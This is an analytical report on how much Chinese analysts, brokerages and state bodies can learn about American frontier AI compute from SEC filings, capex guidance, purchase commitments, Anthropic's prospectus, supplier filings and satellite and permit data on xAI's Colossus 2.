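# What China Can See of American Frontier AI Training and Computing Capacity

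## What there is to see and who in China is looking

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day. In the United States, these models are trained by a handful of companies known as frontier labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large data centers. Chinese companies, investors and ministries have reasons to follow this work closely. How much could an informed reader in Beijing know about it in December 2026?

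How much China can see depends on which of six things the reader wants to know about: how much the American companies spend in total, where their data centers are and how they get power, how many AI chips they have installed, what share of those chips goes to training, what methods the labs use in training, and which models they have built but not released. The list runs roughly from the most open to the most hidden. For an American looking at China, the order seems closer to reversed.

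### From spending to unreleased models

Total spending is the easiest to find because companies listed on American stock exchanges report their capital expenditure, or capex, every quarter. Capex is money spent on lasting assets such as AI servers, but not on the electricity they use or the wages of the engineers who maintain them.

Data center sites and their power supply are hard to hide. A large AI data center needs rows of cooling units that satellites can photograph, and its diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, which local governments often post online. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers, describes in its working notes, *Methodology*, how its staff combine these images and permits with company statements. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six separate estimates of the power each building can draw, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts,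 and settled on 147. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists Abilene as one of seven American sites in the Stargate group, with a combined planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts.

Even a sharp photograph of a building does not show how the chips inside are wired. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked to work on one job. Fifty thousand chips connected to train a single model are a cluster, but they would not be if they were scattered over ten cities, each answering chatbot questions on its own.

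The third item on the list is the compute stock, all the AI chips a company or country has installed at a given time. An observer can measure compute, the processing capacity used to train or run AI models, in chips or in arithmetic operations. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their processing speed. Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of all the chips at a site and divides by the peak speed of one H100, which it puts at 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 8-bit number format common in training. A thousand chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2,500 H100-equivalents. The planned Stargate sites would have about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

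Nobody outside the companies has a complete count. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database held 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the world total is also an estimate. The errors are smaller for a single site, where Epoch AI expects its figure for the power going to computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

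From here on the view gets much worse. To know what share of the stock goes to training, an observer has to know what the chips are doing. A training run is one continuous effort to produce a model, using a set number of chips for a set time, and its size is a total of FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying 2.5 by 3.1. Suppose a lab uses 100,000 H100s for 90 days and gets 40% of their peak speed. The run then comes to

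100,000 × (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

A satellite image helps estimate the first number in that product, but not the efficiency or the length of the run. If the lab used half the chips for half the time, the total would fall to a quarter and the building would look the same. The tenant is often unclear too. Epoch AI notes that the terms on which labs rent a given data center, including how much of it they use, are often secret.

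How much outsiders can learn about a lab's training methods depends on what the lab chooses to release. Outsiders can use a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, but the company keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Anyone can download and inspect the weights of an open-weight model. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) lists GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both Chinese, among recent examples. An engineer who downloads the weights can learn how large a model is and how its parts fit together, but not what data went into it. With a closed model, an engineer has only its answers and whatever the lab has written about it.

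Outsiders learn about a lab's unreleased models from what it announces or accidentally reveals. In the spring of 2026, a configuration error at Anthropic exposed a draft blog post about a model code-named Capybara. On April 7 the company announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview, open only to selected organizations because of its skill at finding security flaws in software. Labs may have other models that they have neither announced nor accidentally revealed.

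### Who is looking

Stock analysts are probably the most regular Chinese readers of American companies' financial reports. Chinese firms make optical modules, which carry data between servers as light, and American data centers are a large market for them. Analysts who cover these firms therefore need to know what Microsoft and Amazon plan to buy.

The work is quick and fairly thorough. By November 2, 2026, less than five weeks after the third quarter ended, the brokerage CSC Financial had calculated that only Microsoft among the four big American cloud companies still covered its investment from operating cash flow, according to 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026). In May, Xiong Li of Guosen Securities noted in 熊 (2026), *人工智能行业专题：2026Q1海外大厂CapEx和ROIC总结梳理*, that Microsoft's quarterly capex was below forecasts, and attributed the dip to normal swings in construction and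 the delivery dates of leased equipment.

Some of these notes cover sites and chips as well as money. 西南证券's *海外科技公司2025Q3业绩总结* (2025), a review by the brokerage Southwest Securities, drew on American executives' conference calls with investors. Its analysts identified electricity as the main bottleneck. They also recorded Microsoft's plan to increase its AI compute by more than 80% in 2025 and double its data center footprint within two years, and Amazon's plan to double its power capacity again by 2027.

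The business press carries such findings to a wider public. The Securities Times (证券时报), a financial newspaper run by the Communist Party's People's Daily, reported in *云厂商纷纷上调资本支出 机构上调AI服务器出货量增幅预期* that cloud companies were raising their capital spending.

Company strategists leave fewer traces, since they have no reason to publish. One trace is a remark by the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, which Stan reported in November in *China's AI financing gap* (2026): "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." The founder must have had some idea of what the largest models cost, but the remark doesn't show where that idea came from. It could rest on published American figures or just on DeepSeek's own bills.

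State research institutes are another audience. The best known in this field is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which publishes its own estimates of American computing power. China also has an older and much larger system for collecting and analyzing foreign science and technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University counts some 100,000 people working in it, under statutes that go back to 1958. According to CSET, American intelligence agencies use open sources to support secret reporting, while their Chinese counterparts turn to open sources first. Mandarin has a single word, *qingbao*, for both "information" and "intelligence". The 100,000 figure covers every field of science, with no separate count for AI. CSET describes the system in order to argue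 that Washington should build its own, which gives it some reason to stress how well the Chinese one works.

China's armed forces also use open sources. Haver (2023), in *Private Eyes*, found that private companies, state-owned firms and universities sell open-source research services and data to the People's Liberation Army.

The Ministry of State Security, which runs China's civilian intelligence service and secret police, seldom reveals what it is following, so a signed article by its minister, Chen Yixin, is unusually useful. It ran on September 13, 2026, in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Chen warned of a "disruptive upgrade" in the means of cyber attack and defense, and gave two closed American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*,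 notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, likewise found no example of an attack in the article.

### Free, sold and secret sources

Some of the sources these readers use are free to anyone: company accounts, local permits, low-resolution satellite images and Epoch AI's database. Others are for sale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contrasts Epoch AI's open work with the data center model of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its findings to companies. Everlyn and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis follows more than 5,000 facilities worldwide and projects American data center capacity of 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. High-resolution satellite images are also sold commercially, and Epoch AI buys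 its own through a reseller.

The last kind is what someone obtains secretly, through theft, a recruited insider or a break-in. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged China "almost certain" to keep using both lawful and unlawful means in the AI race, including economic espionage. American law defines economic espionage as stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The company's judgment is a forecast of China's general behavior and does not show that any particular lab has lost a secret.

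Information sometimes moves between the three categories. FactSet, an American data company, sells its forecasts to investors, but its forecast of about $720 billion in 2026 capex for the big four cloud companies appeared on a free Chinese financial site, in 中财网's *北美云厂资本开支翻倍 AI算力链迎全球共振* (2026). Anthropic's draft about its new model was a company secret until the configuration error let anyone read it without breaking in. The category depends on how the reader got the information, not on whether the owner meant to share it.

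### Available, obtained, acted on

Much writing about what China knows conflates three claims that need different evidence: that a person in China could get a piece of information, that someone in China did get it, and that having it changed a decision. The third is the hardest to establish.

Anyone can show that an air quality permit is available on a Texas government website by opening the page, but that doesn't show who else has opened it. Guosen's note, by contrast, proves that at least one Chinese brokerage had Microsoft's figure by the beginning of May. An April 17 article in 中国电子报 (2026), the trade newspaper China Electronics News, is also good evidence of information obtained. In it, Shi Haoran, of the accounting school at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing, discussed Claude Mythos at length only ten days after its launch, including the 12 large technology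 companies and 40-odd other organizations with permission to use it. Shi needed only the leaked draft and Anthropic's announcement.

Chen's article shows that the Ministry of State Security knows of the two models and takes their abilities seriously. It does not show that the ministry has inside knowledge, because nothing Chen is reported to have written about the models goes beyond what the American companies and the press had already made public. The ministry may still have such knowledge, since an intelligence service does not print its best material in a journal. Public evidence therefore sets only a minimum on what the ministry has obtained.

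Evidence that information changed a decision is the rarest kind. The item on 中财网 reported brokerage analysts' view that American spending might force China's internet companies to build faster. This is a prediction by people who recommend shares in the firms that would supply the equipment. Confirming it would require something like a board paper or a budget that cites the American figures as a reason. CSET says China's leaders rely on science and technology intelligence for national decisions, but this describes the system in general and does not show whether a particular figure about American compute influenced anyone in Beijing.

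The accuracy of such numbers matters because a government may set its own pace by what it believes its rival is doing. Chen himself, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig (2026), calls AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers. Better information does not always calm such a rivalry. In the formal model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close may race harder and take more risk. The size of the gap also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, where the state that is behind holds off from using a risky technology until it has caught up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile. In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives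 Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, worth one step forward, and unsafe development, worth one and a half. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and, on weaker evidence, when they were behind. Both results came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the players were individuals, not governments. They could also see their opponent's moves correctly, which governments may be unable to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race tends to increase secrecy, and that officials afraid of lagging might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Under those conditions they would be reacting to estimates, which simple mistakes can distort. Epoch AI once misidentified the type of cooling equipment at a Microsoft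 data center in Wisconsin and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Its researchers caught the error, but a planner in Beijing who had accepted the figure would have been responding to capacity that did not exist.

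## Spending disclosed to American investors

An American company that sells shares to the public must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market. The reports are free on the SEC's website. They give exact figures for what a company has spent and a fair idea of what it will spend next, but they rarely include the number of chips.

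### Required reports and voluntary forecasts

A publicly traded American company files a Form 10-K once a year, with audited accounts, a list of risks and a discussion of how much cash the business will need. After each of the other three quarters it files a shorter, unaudited Form 10-Q. If something important happens between these reports, such as signing a major contract outside its ordinary business, the company usually has four business days to file a Form 8-K. A company about to sell shares to the public for the first time files a prospectus on Form S-1, which is often the most informative of these documents because new investors have no earlier reports to consult.

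Whether a company must disclose something often depends on whether it is "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would care about it. The company and its lawyers make that judgment first. A contract that would transform a small supplier may be immaterial to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Some accounting rules are firmer. For example, a company must disclose when a single customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, though it does not have to name the customer.

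Executives disclose more on earnings calls, the conference calls they hold with stock analysts after each quarter. The calls are voluntary, and so is capex guidance, a company's public forecast of its capex for a coming period. SEC rules forbid a company to give important news only to favored analysts, so the calls are open to everyone, including analysts in China, and transcripts circulate within hours.

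The figures for past spending are quite trustworthy. Auditors check them once a year, and an executive who knowingly falsified them would risk a fraud case. Guidance on future spending is only a forecast, and companies revise it often.

### Capex in the autumn of 2026

The four largest spenders together spent more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of their reports. The table gives the figures for each company. Microsoft's quarterly figure is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

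| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 | Guidance for 2026, as of October | Guidance for 2026, as of January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | $200 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | $115–135 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | $170 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) |

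A company's guidance for the year, minus what it has already spent, shows how much it expects to spend in the remaining months. Alphabet had spent about $132 billion by the end of September, so its guidance implies $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter. The low end is 23% above the quarterly record it had just set.

The four companies' plans in the January column total more than $640 billion. By October, the total had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion, so a Chinese planner who had relied on the January figures would have been at least $60 billion too low. Microsoft, however, cut its figure by $5 billion in October because capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. Outsiders could also infer from this that some of its suppliers were behind schedule.

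In September 2026 the credit rating agency Moody's projected that the six largest American hyperscalers would spend over $785 billion in 2026 and might approach $1 trillion in 2027, according to the Chinese business publication Caixin Global. The 2026 figure fits the companies' own guidance reasonably well, since it leaves at least $45 billion for the two not in the table. Fitzgerald thinks four companies alone will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027. On their October calls, Amazon said it expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet said it expected a significant increase, but neither gave a number.

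Capex also leaves out some construction. Meta holds a 20% share in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and it will rent the finished buildings. Its partners pay for the other 80%, so Meta's capex will exclude roughly $33 billion of construction for its own use. Fitzgerald was unsure whether it would include even Meta's 20%. Amazon's quarterly figure in the table includes equipment acquired through finance leases, which resemble buying on credit, while its guidance counts only cash.

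### Promises to spend later

Companies also have to disclose some of the money they have promised but not yet paid. When a company signs for servers, electricity or buildings that it will receive later, accountants call the promise a purchase commitment. The amount does not appear on the balance sheet before delivery (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*), and the big buyers don't all count it the same way.

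Alphabet's purchase commitments grew by $113 billion, from $811 billion at the end of June to $924 billion at the end of September. That is more than twice what the company spent on capex in those three months. It is therefore signing contracts much faster than it is building, and an outsider can conclude that its construction plans stretch well past 2026. In August, 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* analysis which found that Alphabet's description was too vague to show what it is buying. Part of the $924 billion isn't for Google's own use. Alphabet told analysts that its agreements also cover inventory, and it now sells systems built on the TPU, its in-house AI chip, to other companies.

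Companies also disclose in footnotes the leases that have not yet begun. Under the accounting rules, a company that agrees to rent a data center keeps the rent off its balance sheet until the lease starts. Meta had $347 billion of such leases in June. They include Hyperion, its giant project in Louisiana, which it has agreed to rent for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20 years. The disclosed commitment for Hyperion is about $12.3 billion because it covers only the initial term. Meta has also promised to cover losses for the project's bondholders if it leaves early, but it considers that payment unlikely and so records no liability for it.

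The starting date of a lease may be more useful than its amount for tracking the growth of American compute. Meta's lease shows that the company expects to be able to use the Louisiana site in 2029, whereas its capital expenditure shows only that it has spent money.

Journalists have added up the commitments in these footnotes. The *Wall Street Journal* counted about $3 trillion at nine companies, most of it related to AI, compared with capital expenditure of roughly $600 billion over the previous year. In late October Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion at five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle), according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 published a summary within about a day. It gives $1.3 trillion for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, and a total for Alphabet nearly eight times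 that of a year earlier.

The $3 trillion is a poor measure of AI compute. Meta's share includes parts for consumer gadgets, and Alphabet's and Amazon's shares include licenses for films and other content. Some of the leases run for 30 years. The total also mixes dates, because Microsoft had not updated its purchase figure since its annual report for the year to June.

The depreciation period is a smaller clue. Companies publish the number of years over which they spread an asset's cost, based on how long they expect to use it. Alphabet generally uses six years for servers and networking equipment and between seven and 40 for data centers. It also told analysts that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking and 35% to data centers. If nearly all of the quarter's $51.4 billion was technical spending, about $33 billion went into equipment that will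 add some $5.6 billion a year to Alphabet's depreciation until 2032. The six years are management's estimate of how long the equipment will be useful for any purpose, and a chip may stop being good enough for the largest training runs long before that.

A seller's accounts can also expose a buyer's plans. Companies must disclose their backlog, which is revenue under contract that they have not yet earned, along with a rough timetable for earning it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reported a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September. When one customer accounts for a large part of a supplier's backlog, the timetable partly shows when that customer expects to get more compute. Oracle is the clearest case. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which tracks compute contracts, puts Oracle's backlog at about $300 billion and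 attributes all of it to OpenAI.

### From dollars to chips

A reader in Beijing would probably prefer a number of chips to a number of dollars. The conversion is simple to write down:

H100-equivalents bought = capex × AI share × server share ÷ price of one H100-equivalent

The AI share is the part of capex spent on AI rather than on uses such as warehouses or ordinary web hosting. The server share is the part spent on equipment rather than on land, buildings and power supply.

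Alphabet is the best company to try this on because it publishes two of the four inputs. Its spending guidance for 2026 is $195 billion to $205 billion, and its server share in the third quarter was about 65%. It has not quantified the AI share, saying on its October call only that the "vast majority" of spending was going to technical infrastructure that supports its AI work. It also does not publish what it pays for chips. These two inputs are therefore assumptions: an AI share of 70% to 95%, and a price of $15,000 to $40,000 per H100-equivalent, including its share of server and network costs.

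The low estimate combines the lowest capex and AI share with the highest price:

$195 billion × 0.70 × 0.65 ÷ $40,000 ≈ 2.2 million

The high estimate does the opposite:

$205 billion × 0.95 × 0.65 ÷ $15,000 ≈ 8.4 million

The high estimate is 3.8 times the low one. Alphabet's purchases in 2026 would equal between 11% and 42% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed worldwide at the end of 2025.

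Most of this uncertainty comes from the price, which widens the range by a factor of 2.7. The AI share widens it by a factor of 1.4, and the capex figure by only 5%. If the analyst learned the confidential price Alphabet pays, and it was $25,000, the range would narrow to between 3.5 million and 5.1 million, which is far more than further capex reports could narrow it.

The price per H100-equivalent is hard to guess because it depends on which chips the company buys. Suppose a newer chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and costs 1.5 times as much. The buyer then pays 40% less per H100-equivalent, and its average price falls as it spends more of its budget on the new chip. Alphabet also relies heavily on its own TPUs, which have no public list price.

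Applying the same assumptions to all four companies in the table gives between 8 million and 30 million H100-equivalents for 2026. This assumes that the other three have Alphabet's server share, which they may not. It also leaves out rented chips and includes some that a company has paid for but not yet switched on. Without other evidence, capex is close to useless for counting chips, but it is good evidence that American compute is growing fast. The estimated growth from one year to the next is probably more reliable than the estimate for any single year, because errors in the price and the AI share partly cancel out.

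### Where, for whom and for what

Capex totals also don't show where the equipment is. Alphabet's $51.4 billion covers all its sites, with no separate figure for each data center. Small suppliers often disclose more because a single site can be most of their business. In July 2026 TeraWulf, a data center company, filed details of a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, with delivery across 2027 and 2028. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors connects the lease to Anthropic in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

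Whether a supplier names its customer depends largely on the supplier's size. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings. It found 18 relationships between Anthropic and another company, such as a supply contract or a shareholding. The two companies named each other in only four.

Every supplier whose contract with Anthropic is worth 39% or more of its yearly revenue named Anthropic in at least one filing. Akamai, an internet services company, did so when its contracts with Anthropic reached about $11.6 billion over seven years, because the sum had become material. Alphabet and Microsoft, whose contracts are worth about 4% and 2% of their revenue, did not name Anthropic in any filing. Alphabet refers to it as "a private company". Amazon names Anthropic even though the contract is worth only 1.5% of Amazon's revenue.

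The sample is small, with seven suppliers and none between 4% and 39%, but the pattern makes sense given the materiality test. It means that anyone who wants to know what a frontier lab is doing may learn more from the accounts of a small data center landlord than from Google's.

The hyperscalers' totals don't separate training from serving users either. The same server can do both, and the accounts don't distinguish between the two uses. Executives sometimes hint at the split. In October Meta told investors that its AI product Muse was very compute-intensive to run and that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. This suggests that serving users takes up a good deal of Meta's compute, but outsiders can't calculate a percentage from the remark.

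### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's initial public offering made a frontier lab's own accounts public for the first time. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft prospectus confidentially, as the SEC permits during staff review. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26, and the company filed amended versions on November 2 and 10. It listed on Nasdaq later in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

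#### Commitments and suppliers

Readers of the first version of Anthropic's S-1 reached quite different totals for the compute the company has promised to buy. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, and the total with chip leases at up to $750 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

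The first day's press reports disagreed partly because Anthropic had left the totals in its table of contractual commitments blank. It filled them in a week later. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the amended filing gives $895.4 billion for compute and infrastructure. A foreign analyst who had copied a total from the press on the first day would have had a figure between 16% and 39% too low.

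The terms of the largest contracts matter more than the total because they show how much of the money Anthropic must spend. The table draws on Sean and on Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
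| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Google and others, further TPU capacity | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, price and other conditions |

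If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The SpaceXAI amount is a maximum, and either side can end the agreements long before Anthropic reaches it. The last row isn't in the table of commitments, so its amount is in addition to the $895.4 billion.

These details allow a rival to make fairly good guesses about growth that it could not make from a photograph. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $39 billion. Payments of $69.8 billion fall due in the 12 months after September 30. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because some of the payments may be for equipment whose cost Anthropic will spread over several years. But they suggest that the company was preparing to increase its spending on compute by about three quarters within a year.

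A reader also learns that Anthropic runs its work on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. The company has written software that assigns jobs to these chips, and describes this as the result of years of investment. Engineers at Chinese labs, where Nvidia's best chips are hard to get, might well be interested that a frontier lab can use four families of chip, though the prospectus wouldn't help them much in building the software.

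Anthropic also plans to depend less on the cloud companies. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

#### Research spending

The split between research and serving customers is perhaps the most interesting item for an outsider, since it bears on how much of a lab's compute goes to training. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for the research and development of future models. These figures conflict with Zinner's finding that computing and infrastructure of every kind cost 55% of the half-year's $16.3 billion revenue. That is about $9 billion, less than Kahn's figure for research alone.

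The most likely explanation is that Kahn's $9.7 billion includes other research costs, such as salaries. If so, and if the $2.4 billion is all compute, research took about $6.6 billion of the $9 billion spent on compute, or 73%. The share is 80% on Kahn's unadjusted figures. Either way, Anthropic spent most of its compute money on research rather than on serving customers.

Research, though, includes small experiments, abandoned runs and tests of finished models as well as training runs. Research spending of $6.6 billion could cover one enormous training run or many modest ones. The same share might not hold for OpenAI or Google, which have far more people using their products for free.

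#### Risks

Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the list means little, but some of Anthropic's entries are informative. The company warned that it might not get enough compute, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are both its suppliers and its competitors, could put their own needs first. It also said that these suppliers might learn about its compute needs and use the knowledge against it. Anthropic therefore considers information about its compute commercially sensitive, even though it publishes a good deal of it.

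Another risk is that revenue may not keep up. Customers can mostly cut their use or leave at short notice, while the minimum payments to suppliers stay the same. Anthropic's finances were comfortable at the time, though a reader in Beijing could take this risk as a sign that the American expansion is fragile. Sean calculates that before selling any shares to the public, Anthropic had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, about twice what it owed over the next year.

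Mowshowitz highlights a passage on strategy, which he takes to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A foreign competitor can learn from the passage where one of the leading labs is heading. Anthropic's methods for getting there are a different kind of information, which investors don't need.

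#### What Anthropic blacked out

The company attached 33 exhibits to the filing, including several of the contracts. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found that large parts of the commercial agreements were blacked out. An SEC rule, Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, lets a company remove contract details that are not material and that it treats as private or confidential.

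Anthropic removed the price of each chip pod, a block of chips that the supplier installs as a unit. The conversion from dollars to chips lacks this price. With it and the speed of the chips, an analyst could work out what one of the world's largest buyers pays for an H100-equivalent.

Anthropic also removed the capacity units from the disclosed version of its agreement with Amazon. Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in further financing, in steps of $5 billion that each become available when Anthropic's compute reaches a certain level. An outsider can see the amounts of money and that a schedule exists, but not the compute levels, which would show roughly how much compute Anthropic expects to have. Anthropic similarly withheld the revenue targets it must meet to draw on financing from Google.

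Some of the details Anthropic left unredacted are surprisingly specific. Broadcom, which makes chips and leases equipment to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. Anthropic seems to have chosen what to publish and what to black out based on the interests of investors, who need to know about debts but not the number of chips.

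### OpenAI through its partners

OpenAI had no public filing in mid-November 2026, as AIStockWire notes, so outsiders piece together its finances from press reports and other companies' filings. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in compute contracts for OpenAI, compared with $671.5 billion for Anthropic under a narrower definition than the one in Anthropic's prospectus. OpenAI's total includes $300 billion for Oracle and a $250 billion commitment, made in October 2025, to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Amazon has $248 billion in commitments from the two labs together. If $110 billion of this is Anthropic's minimum, about $138 billion is OpenAI's.

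Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts are similar in total size, but the evidence for Anthropic's is better. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable because Anthropic published the terms. For most of OpenAI's contracts, nobody has disclosed whether OpenAI could cancel. The tracker also counts contracts at face value, including those that only set an upper limit. An analyst who uses OpenAI's $730 billion as a forecast might therefore greatly overestimate its spending, and couldn't tell from the published figures.

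Filings by partners are also limited because they describe the supplier's business rather than the lab's. Oracle's backlog may show that OpenAI has ordered a great deal of computing capacity, but it doesn't show how OpenAI divides its compute between research and customers. Anthropic's prospectus was so useful because it disclosed that split for Anthropic.

Anthropic was in the same position until October 2026, and before then its suppliers' filings disclosed only part of its spending. They showed the Kentucky lease and about $35 billion of debt behind Google chips that Anthropic rents, though Cape Fear Advisors had to combine the filings of four other companies to describe the debt. A deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

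Press reports may have been less accurate. Zinner had earlier cited one that put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years. The first version of the prospectus gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years. Zinner does not call this a correction, because the two figures may cover different agreements. Spread evenly over its term, the press figure comes to $40 billion a year, while the prospectus figure comes to about $16 billion. Estimates of OpenAI's spending could easily contain errors of that size.

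### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has filed documents comparable to Anthropic's. It published a prospectus in May 2026, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and has since filed a quarterly report. According to the investment site inter.capital, the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two of SpaceX's clusters, Colossus and Colossus II. Outsiders learned of the contract five months before Anthropic's own prospectus became public.

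By October the arrangement had grown, and Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, which it expected in December. Cape Fear Advisors puts the contracts at 63% of SpaceX's revenue. Even so, SpaceX, which had named Anthropic in its prospectus, called it only "Customer B" in its later quarterly report.

The contracts also mean that the size of the Colossus clusters overstates what xAI can use, because xAI cannot train its own models on chips that Anthropic rents. The rent alone does not show how many chips Anthropic gets because, as with capex, the price per chip is missing. But unlike the hyperscalers' totals, these contracts connect a sum of money to two particular clusters, whose buildings anyone can look at.

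## Colossus 2, a data center read from announcements, permits and satellite images

Colossus 2 is in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, began building it in early 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI, including the data center, in February 2026. In late November 2026, Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity, more than any other AI data center known to Epoch AI. Outsiders can follow its growth almost month by month because Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, boasts about it online and much of its equipment is outdoors.

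### The first 110,000 chips

xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet and two neighboring sites on March 7, 2025, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. By August 22 the SemiAnalysis team could count 119 air-cooled chillers there. These are boxes of refrigeration equipment with fans on top, which carry heat away from the chips. The team estimated that they could remove about 200 megawatts of heat, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a dated record of the construction, gives 121 chillers on September 8 and also 200 megawatts.

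SemiAnalysis found no substation or turbines in its image of the site. The electricity was coming from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where xAI had bought a former power plant and was installing gas turbines. In May the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, had correctly announced that there would be no turbines in Memphis, but an analyst who looked only there would have missed the power supply.

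A supplier's accounts pointed to much larger plans. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out turbines, had orders for about 1,700 megawatts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put xAI's share at 67%, or about 1,140 megawatts. About 240 megawatts of that was for Colossus 1, xAI's older data center in Memphis. The remaining 900 megawatts was more than four times what the new site could then cool.

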